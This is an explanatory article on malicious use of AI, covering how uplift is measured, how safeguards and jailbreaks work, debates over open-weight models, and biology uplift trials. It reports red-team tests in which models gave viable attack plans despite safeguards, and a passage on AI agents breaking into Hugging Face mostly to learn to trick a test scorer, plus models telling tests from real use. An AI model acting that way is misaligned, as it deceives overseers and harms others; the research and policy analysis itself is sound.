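# Malicious use of AI: how much current systems help attackers, and why safeguards fail

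## What malicious use, uplift and safeguards mean

Malicious use of AI, or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. A criminal who has a chatbot write fraudulent messages is misusing it, and so is a spy agency that uses an AI agent to carry out its break-ins. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, instead of only answering questions. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which are measures that keep an AI system from helping with harm. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

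Misuse still happens, and much of it involves models well below the strongest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from state espionage to a network of fake dating apps. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The more capable Fable and Mythos classes were used in only one case, which involved illicit distillation, where someone trains their own model on another model's answers.

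Heavier safeguards may have kept attackers away from the strongest models, or the attackers may not have needed those models. Anthropic credits the heavier safeguards with greatly reducing what Mythos can do in harmful cyber tasks. Its cases can't show which explanation is right, because they are the most notable of those the company caught. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing how much a given model helps an attacker and what prevents the attacker from getting that help.

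### Misuse, accidents and systems with their own aims

Misuse requires a person who intends harm. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose for a patient, the result may be terrible, but it is an accident because nobody intended the harm. The term also excludes AI systems that act on aims of their own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did so mostly to learn how to trick the scorer of a test they were taking. Bengio and colleagues warn that such categories overlap. A criminal's agent that goes further than the criminal asked, for example, would fall into two of them.

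Intention matters in practice because an attacker, unlike an accident, can search for a safeguard's weak spots, for example by rewording a request that was refused. Intention is also hard to detect. A question about gaps in a country's plans for responding to a biological attack could come from an official who wants to close them or from someone who wants to exploit them. Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use in this way, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

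In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement of the problem, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which excludes unintended harm. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and so available to more people, to make new attacks possible, and to make the typical attack better targeted and harder to trace.

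### Uplift

Uplift is an attacker's success rate with AI minus their success rate with the best alternative available to them, such as a search engine or a textbook. A model that only repeats what anyone can find on the first page of search results gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

Suppose 1,000 beginners each try to break into a practice computer. Half are randomly assigned to use an AI model and half to use a search engine, which makes this a randomised controlled trial. Fifteen people (3%) succeed with the model and five (1%) with the search engine. It would be accurate to report either that AI made beginners 3 times as likely to succeed, or that it raised their success rate by 2 percentage points and 97% failed even with its help.

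Both the ratio and the difference need to be read alongside the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 3% is a tripling that adds 2 points. A rise from 30% to 90% is also a tripling, but it adds 60 points, while a rise from 50% to 52% also adds 2 points but would hardly be noticeable. The difference is more useful for estimating damage, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. A 2-point rise means 200 more break-ins over 10,000 attempts, but only one more over 50.

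Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) nonetheless prefer the ratio. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, they divide performance with AI by performance without it, because a ratio has no units and so can be compared across tasks scored in quite different ways. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. That seems reasonable if the task really is impossible without AI, but a small trial can produce a zero by luck. If 5% of people would manage the task alone, a comparison group of 20 will have no successes more than a third of the time.

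Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a third condition in such trials, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, nobody can tell whether the person and the model achieved the result together or the person merely passed on the model's answer. Because no ethical trial can have people build a real weapon, researchers use safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one, and then have to argue that the resemblance is close enough.

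The comparison group is supposed to work without AI, but its members may use it anyway. They usually keep their internet access, and search engines now have AI built in. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, that participants may also use commercial AI tools after hours. If this help raises the comparison group's score, the measured uplift will be too small.

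Sources also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies the term to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which has rarely used it, meant the improvement of one model version over another. In Anthropic's threat report, it means how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Investigators have to estimate this because they can't observe the same attacker working over the same period without AI.

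Uplift also depends on who receives the help. A novice has almost no chance of success alone, so a model can multiply that chance many times and still leave it low. An expert may have succeeded anyway, but gains time or a wider choice of targets. An organised group already has specialists, so AI mostly adds labour. A trial on one of these populations is weak evidence about the others, and McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to state whom they counted as novices. The boundaries between these populations are also shifting, at least in computer crime. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy who each sustained campaigns against many victims, on a scale that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

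Help with information differs from help with execution. A chatbot can explain a step to someone who may lack the skill, patience or equipment to carry it out, while an agent carries out the step itself. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, AI executed or coordinated the work, while humans picked the targets and reviewed the stolen material. In biology, for now, someone who gets an explanation of a laboratory procedure still has to do the laboratory work. A test that scores only written answers measures help with information, and can miss most of what an agent adds.

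### The safeguards, in order

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI policy research centre GovAI, sorts five practices into three levels: the model, the service through which people use it, and governance. Filtering the training data and further training afterwards change the model. Monitoring and access control are part of the service. GovAI places testing before release under governance because the results inform the decision to release and the design of the other four practices.

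Suppose a user asks a model for help in making a pathogen more dangerous. The first safeguard was applied months earlier, before the main training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. At that stage the developer can use keyword lists and automated sorting to remove documents on weapons or on the engineering of pathogens. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a paper on how the same controls could serve censorship, explains that this goes deeper than later measures because a model cannot produce information absent from its training unless somebody trains it in afterwards or supplies it in the conversation. Removing documents also makes the model less useful, since research on pathogens helps it assist with vaccines, as noted in *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, a body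 of large AI developers. And a model may still piece together a dangerous ability from texts that look harmless individually.

If the model has the knowledge, the next safeguard is refusal training. Developers collect harmful requests, pair them with polite refusals, and train the finished model to imitate those refusals. Then people, or other AI systems following written principles, compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This training changes what the model tends to say but leaves its knowledge in place. Developers have also tried to delete knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, but others can often restore it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is one that works reliably across many harmful requests in a field.

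Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that read the request, the answer or the model's internal activity and block what looks harmful. A typical filter gives each text a probability of being harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the filter blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also more biologists with ordinary questions.

A filter of this sort checks the current exchange, while account monitoring follows a user over time and looks for patterns, such as repeated probing for sensitive information. The developer can then warn the user, close the account or inform the authorities. Monitoring often detects misuse only after it has occurred, so some of the harm may already have happened.

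Access limits, the first safeguard a new user meets, determine who may use a model and which of its abilities they may use. A developer can release a model to a small group of partners before everyone else, block countries under sanctions, or require proof of identity before unlocking certain functions. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described refusal training and the automated monitoring of requests and answers as common practice, but classed identity checks as experimental. It also listed measures outside the AI industry, such as the screening of orders by companies that make DNA.

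The safeguards a developer puts in place depend on testing before release. Under Google DeepMind's plans, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers choose tasks that track the abilities an attacker would need for severe harm. If the model does badly at them, the developer can argue that it is not capable enough to be dangerous and that heavier safeguards are unnecessary. If it does well, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls safeguards in that position "load bearing".

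A mistake in testing affects everything that relies on the results. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A poor score can also mean the testers failed to bring out what the model can do.

### Closed and open-weight models

Most of these measures assume that the developer runs the model. This is true of closed models, which people use through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor their use, change the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its answers, are available as files. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. "Open source" is a stricter term that usually also requires the training code and data.

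| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Data removed before training | Part of the model | Still part of the model, unless someone trains the material in |
| Refusal training | Part of the model | Part of the model, but users can train it away |
| Filters | The developer runs them | They run only if the user chooses to run them |
| Account monitoring | The developer can see use | The developer sees nothing of private use |
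| Access limits | The developer can shut a user out | None that the developer can enforce |

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can take the model down, which will deter casual users, but copies on private computers remain, and the developer cannot make anybody install a corrected version. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, except that the thief might hold one of the strongest models in existence. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

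Open-weight models also have considerable benefits. Researchers can examine them in ways a closed service does not allow, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people who could never afford to train a large model can adapt one to their own language. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

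One common way to weigh the two sides is by marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk resembles uplift, but its baseline changes because each open-weight model, once released, counts among the tools attackers already have. The next model can then seem harmless if it adds little to the existing danger. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the one before, each could be judged a minor addition, even though together they would have added five points.

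## Four views of the danger

Most people who study malicious use agree that attackers try to use AI and that some succeed. They disagree about how dangerous this is and what to do about it. Some think that safeguards already fail on modest systems, so stronger systems will bring worse misuse. Others answer that AI gives attackers little they didn't already have. Several developers and biosecurity specialists think safeguards work wherever a developer pays for them. Some counter-terrorism specialists complain that governments and AI companies watch for rare catastrophes while ordinary harms grow.

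### Safeguards fail on modest systems, and capability is rising

In October 2026, the Belfer Center, which does research on security policy at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by the computer scientist Stephen Casper and several co-authors. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it happened, while they can still prevent it. Casper and his co-authors imagine a cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack, and study how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to it.

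The view has three premises. Safeguards already fail on systems well below the strongest. Capability is rising, so each failure will give an attacker more help than the last. And the failures come from choices about how to build, release and regulate models, which somebody has to decide to change. If all this is right, misuse will get worse unless developers and governments change their practice. The conclusion is conditional, and the authors think there is still time to act, according to Pazzanese (2026), who interviewed Casper in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

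Two recent tests support the first premise. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all, despite their safeguards, given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, found in a pilot test that almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful uplift. It published the results in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Both tests judged only what the models wrote, so they show that harmful help gets past safeguards, but not that anybody could have carried out the plans.

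*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) illustrates the second premise with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. With guidance from AI, a similar group could do far more damage, because knowledge that once required specialists would be available to anyone who meant harm. When the paper came out in March 2025, some systems without safeguards against bioweapons were already outperforming experts on numerous virology tests.

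Casper and the co-authors count a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper told Pazzanese that certain laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, use similar thresholds to define critical risks or incidents. The paper ends with nine predictions about how the first major attack of this kind may occur, each of which the event itself could prove wrong. In the interview, Casper said the means will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, since these are the risks that mainly concern companies and government institutes. Casper also said the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

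The forecast about the model is hard to refute because almost any closed model will look poorly safeguarded once somebody has used it in a massacre. A fair test requires deciding beforehand which models count as well protected. The forecast about means could more easily prove wrong. The Government Accountability Office's investigators obtained plans for mass-casualty bombings in American cities, and a bombing can kill more than 50 people without biology, hacking, or more than ordinary chemistry.

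### Attackers lack skill and materials more than information

The opposing view is that chatbots add little to the danger. Information about weapons was public long before chatbots existed, and most would-be attackers fail because they lack skill, materials or a working organisation, which chatbots don't supply.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) made this case for biology. Casper was a co-author, which is less surprising given that the paper judged the models of its day and left open what later ones might do. It reviewed published research on two ways AI might help an attacker. A chatbot might help someone gather information and plan, and specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict protein structures, might help someone design a new toxin or pathogen.

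No study comparing chatbots with ordinary internet access had shown a statistically significant gain. Peppin and colleagues found no known case in which misuse of the specialised tools caused real harm. They thought the risk came mainly from states and highly trained users, because using such tools well takes expertise, money and staff. They also expected the tools to improve unevenly, since biological data is expensive to produce and often proprietary.

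Their main theoretical point concerns what biosecurity researchers call the biorisk chain. An attacker must get from an intention to a plan, from the plan to a living organism, and from the organism to an effective release, and a failure at any stage ends the attempt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly, then a 1% chance of producing the organism, then a 10% chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. A chatbot that made the planning perfect would raise this only to 1 in 1,000. But a system that raised the chance of producing the organism from 1% to 10% would raise the overall chance to 1 in 200, without improving the planning.

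The argument therefore depends on AI being of little use at the hardest stage, which was a reasonable belief in 2024. Peppin and colleagues stressed tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. They also quoted OpenAI's judgement that its o1 models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. The case of Aum Shinrikyo also supports their view, since the group had trained scientists and a great deal of money but killed nobody in its attempts at biological attacks.

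Peppin and colleagues did not claim that this would last. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible. They noted that chatbots might also help with laboratory work, by finding out why an experiment had failed, and that few studies had examined this. By 2026 CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank that is generally sceptical of alarm, accepted that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A novice would still need manual skill and a laboratory, but a finding about the chatbots of 2024 is weak evidence of how high the skill barrier is today.

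CSIS extends the sceptical argument from biology to terrorism in general. Terrorist groups are conservative about technology because failure does them so much harm. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to it. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. When groups do adopt a technology, others have usually already shown that it works, as with the Islamic State's use of social media. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism.

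CSIS expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A chatbot can speed up research, translation and planning, but it can't provide money, experience or trust between conspirators, or keep an untrained attacker from panicking. AI will probably make low-level attackers modestly more competent. A second article from West Point, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, similarly argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt.

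But a chatbot is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and it is becoming more reliable. The historical pattern is therefore as good a reason to expect terrorists to use AI for everything else as it is to doubt that they will soon design new pathogens. Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, seems to fit this pattern. Antonia Juelich, one of Casper's co-authors, interviewed former members in 2025 and 2026, who said that they had begun using AI years earlier. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the group has made AI part of its combat and its daily operations. CSIS allows for such a case, saying that small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks. Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorists' use of AI, argue that anything that makes an attack easier to plan and prepare is especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic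 State because these movements are so decentralised. Yet they also reject what they call narratives of pandemonium.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January on a meeting of fifty experts from universities, industry and government, who broadly agreed that hackers' adoption of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state hackers still relied mainly on deceptive messages, stolen passwords and known software flaws, because these still worked and still made money. The sceptical argument is weaker for hacking than for biology, though. A hacker needs no laboratory or rare materials, and an AI agent can do much of the work itself, so hacking lacks one of the main barriers in the biorisk chain.

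### Safeguards work where developers pay for them

David Stiefel is more hopeful than Casper, though he does not deny that the danger is real. He directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In the Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (September 2026), he complains that debates about AI and biology tend to divide into people who see little reason for concern and people who see an existential risk, with competing assumptions on both sides and not enough evidence.

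Stiefel's evidence is the Anthropic threat report, which describes people attempting dangerous things with the company's models, including biological research with possible harmful uses. Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its defences and, when appropriate, shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies. Stiefel concludes that the risks in the report are manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards and detection, and that they will stay manageable if the safeguards grow with the technology.

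This view leads to a policy only if protection is also uneven. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, finds large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported that three in five AI models had failed its terrorism safety test, according to CBS News (*Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). The other two in five passed, so some developers can meet the standard. On this view, the sensible remedy is to bring other developers up to the level of the best ones.

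Other developers may also lack an economic incentive to adopt safeguards voluntarily. A developer that runs filters and monitoring pays for them and annoys some legitimate users, while strangers bear most of the harm if it goes without them. CSIS likewise complains that independent developers who share models on public sites have had little incentive to build in safeguards.

Stiefel's evidence is incomplete, however, because a company can only report the misuse it finds. Even if Anthropic stopped every attempt it detected, those could be nearly all the attempts or one in a hundred, and its report would look much the same. Stiefel rightly praises the company's openness, but judging its safeguards also requires a count of the attempts it missed. Victims of attacks, or the police who investigate them, are more likely to supply that count than the developer.

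Open-weight models are a bigger problem. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues, in reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that safeguards trained into a model offer little or no defence once the model is open. Many companies that release open models have included few significant safeguards, and users can train away the ones that exist. Anthropic detected and disrupted misuse of Claude, but a developer cannot do the same for a model that users have downloaded.

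So "raise the rest to that level" can mean improving the safeguards on a poorly run closed model, but for a company that publishes weights, it may mean not publishing some models at all. Developers disagree about that. In July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting open-weight AI, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which leaves open the hard question of which capabilities are dangerous.

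### Rare catastrophes draw attention away from ordinary harms

Companies and governments mainly test whether AI can help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. But most terrorists use guns and bombs, and most criminals want money. AI can already help both groups. Attention and money are limited, so a company that spends nearly all of its effort on preventing pandemics will guard poorly against likelier harms, and it should shift some of that effort to them.

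An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, argues that AI companies should give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and hire terrorism experts to address them. It also argues that this is in the companies' own interest, because AI already polls badly with Americans and a major attack planned with a chatbot could bring the unpredictable, heavy-handed regulation that the companies hope to avoid. CSIS partly agrees. It expects AI to matter most in propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and the daily upkeep of terrorist organisations, and warns that analysts who look only at spectacular attacks will misunderstand how such movements survive.

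In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) goes further and calls AI doom a dangerous distraction. Lawson argues that in the late 1990s, stories of technological catastrophe helped draw American attention away from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism, and that officials are now repeating the error with AI. Lawson's example is an August 2026 report in which the House Intelligence Committee warned of "Black Swan" AI risks, meaning rare, extreme events that few people foresee.

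The history supports the general warning better than the specific charge against technology. Another Combating Terrorism Center article describes officials under President George W. Bush who discounted al-Qaeda because they were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq, not with technology. The attacks of 2001 can also be used as evidence against Lawson, because they were a rare catastrophe that killed more people than thousands of ordinary attacks. Anyone who had planned only for the typical terrorist attack of the 1990s would also have missed them.

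Counting attacks will therefore not settle how much effort each kind of harm deserves. A company can use CSIS's figure of 80% to judge what the next attack will probably look like, but not which attack would kill the most people. Still, a company doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of work. The Government Accountability Office's test involved bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, so a company that took it seriously would be acting on both Casper's worries and those of the counter-terrorism specialists.

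### From weak systems to strong ones

Safeguard failures on modest systems do not necessarily mean that stronger ones will be misused in worse ways. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they apply heavier safeguards to more capable models. If protection rises with capability, failures on weak models are poor evidence about strong ones.

The pilot test in the Combating Terrorism Center's article on guardrails came with a useful distinction. A model's capability sets the limit on how much uplift it could give, while its guardrails and its general disposition determine how much of that it actually gives. As a rough approximation, the expected uplift is the uplift a fully cooperative model would give, multiplied by the share of attackers whom the safeguards fail to stop. If a new model could give three times as much help as the old one, its safeguards must let through only a third as many attackers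 to keep the danger level. (The share has to refer to attackers and not to requests, because someone who meets a refusal can simply try again.)

Attackers can also choose between models. The figures below are invented, and give uplift as percentage points added to an attacker's chance of success.

| Model | Uplift if fully cooperative | Attackers stopped | Expected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest closed model, this year | 20 points | 95% | 1 point |
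| Best open-weight model, this year | 4 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Strongest closed model, next year | 60 points | 99% | 0.6 points |
| Best open-weight model, next year | 20 points | 0% | 20 points |

In this example, the developer of the closed model can truthfully say that its new model is safer than the old one, although it is three times as capable. But an attacker who can choose between models gets five times as much help as before, because the best open-weight model has caught up with last year's closed one. Stiefel's optimism about well-protected companies and Casper's pessimism about misuse as a whole are therefore both correct here.

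So the inference holds, after a delay, for any ability that attackers can get from a less protected model, but it fails for abilities that only the strongest closed models have, provided their safeguards improve quickly enough. The delay is short. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put open-weight models a few months behind closed ones, and Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about six months and expects it to persist. Even CSIS, which doubts that AI will transform terrorism, thinks the newest models on public sites are probably not far behind those of the large companies. Safeguards on the strongest models therefore give defenders a few months, which may be enough to repair many known software flaws but is not much time to prepare hospitals for an engineered disease.

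Attackers may not switch between models as freely as the example assumes. Running a large model takes hardware and some skill, and the people in Anthropic's report used Claude even though they could have downloaded a model that nobody monitored. Perhaps they wanted the better model, or didn't expect the company to catch them. But attackers who did switch to an open-weight model would not appear in Anthropic's records, so the report can't show how many there are.

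Astral Codex Ten accepts that open-weight models will help criminals but doubts that the result will be a catastrophe. The median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents that Wikipedia lists is zero. The post argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and the doubling might mean two deaths from poisoned letters instead of one. The public would then panic, and the government would ban the models long before anyone could wipe out a town. The best objection, according to the post, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The post replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be alarming enough to provoke a response.

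That answer is plausible for hacking, where attacks happen every day. For biology, it assumes that somebody will notice AI's part in a small attack, but if the attacker ran the model on a private computer, its developer has no user account to inspect. Since a ban can't recall models that have already been released, the argument works only if each new model is a small enough step that the danger from the last one released before the ban is still tolerable.

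### The factual questions

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions that evidence could at least partly answer.

- Does AI help at the stage where attackers usually fail? Peppin and colleagues thought in 2024 that it did not. Trials in which people do the practical work can show whether that is still true.
- When a developer releases a more capable model, do its safeguards improve by at least as much? Casper and Stiefel would both change their forecasts if the answer turned out to be different from what they expect.
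- How far behind are the least protected models, and how many attackers are able and willing to switch to them?
- What share of misuse do developers catch? Stiefel's case needs it to be high, and the companies' own reports can't establish that.
- Can a developer protect a model in a way that survives publication of its weights? If not, bringing every developer up to the level of the best means keeping some models closed.
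- Would a small attack come before a large one, and would investigators recognise what AI had contributed?
- How much harm do ordinary fraud, violence and propaganda with AI cause now, and how fast is it growing? Counter-terrorism specialists are confident that it is the more probable danger, but a company dividing its budget also needs to know the size of the loss.

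## How much AI helps people who want biological weapons

Sceptics doubt that AI helps much with biological weapons, largely because making one requires laboratory work, where they think AI is of little use. Early studies could not settle this because they tested only written plans and answers. In 2024, RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students written tasks about making a biological threat. Their answers were slightly better with GPT-4, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

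Developers were slow to follow up with larger trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven AI companies, listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six (apparently excluding OpenAI's older study). In Anthropic's trial, which involved no lab work, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

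### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had done at most two weeks of relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

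The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They were given goals but had to find a method themselves, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and do the work by hand. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, because the study was testing how much the models could contribute rather than how much help a developer would allow.

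*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) mainly measured whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). If two more participants with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helps or hinders novices. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even if AI doubled the success rate from 4% to 8%, the AI group would do worse in about one in ten trials of this size.

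Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. Before the trial, they also asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) to estimate the outcome.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

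If the forecasters had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The trial is good evidence against the large effect that specialists expected, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence for or against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

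The results for individual steps look better for AI. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The clearest gain was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body). 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%).

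A person who never gets past the first step of a task also misses the second and third, so one early lead can carry through a whole task, and the 21 steps should not be counted as 21 separate pieces of evidence. To combine the tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the true effect is positive. They added this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the result as a best guess. It suggests that AI probably helped a little and probably did not triple the chance of success on a typical task.

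One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The author also values the trial for showing how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about widely. Five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks with a search engine and some videos.

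### Similar models, tested on paper

Anthropic's small planning trial had shown a notable gain, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested written and computer-based work with more people, more time and several models at once. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

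The study had 57 participants. Ten had no scientific background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. The tasks came from eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biosecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Active Site's participants used much the same models.

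Here AI made a large difference. The share of right answers from novices rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times, though more than four answers in five were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers.

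On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, while virologists who had the internet but no AI averaged 0.222. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is unfair to the experts if the novices took longer.

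In one of the eight sets, a long virology design exercise, the people with AI did no better than those without it (0.534 against 0.582). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, and they suspect this removed AI's advantage. If so, a good part of AI's benefit in written exercises comes from finding the right source and extracting what matters from it. The exercise had other problems, including a missing part of the instructions, so this is only weak evidence.

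Zhang and colleagues also used AI systems and text searches to look for signs of trouble with safeguards in what participants wrote, and found none for 89.6% of those with AI. This figure is widely quoted as the share who had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models, but some of them may never have asked for anything a model would refuse, and others may have met a refusal and not mentioned it. The result still suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely got in the way of people working through questions of this kind.

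### Why paper and bench disagree

The two studies used similar models in the same year on people with little biological experience, but their results were nearly opposite. The results of a third, much smaller study fall between them. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

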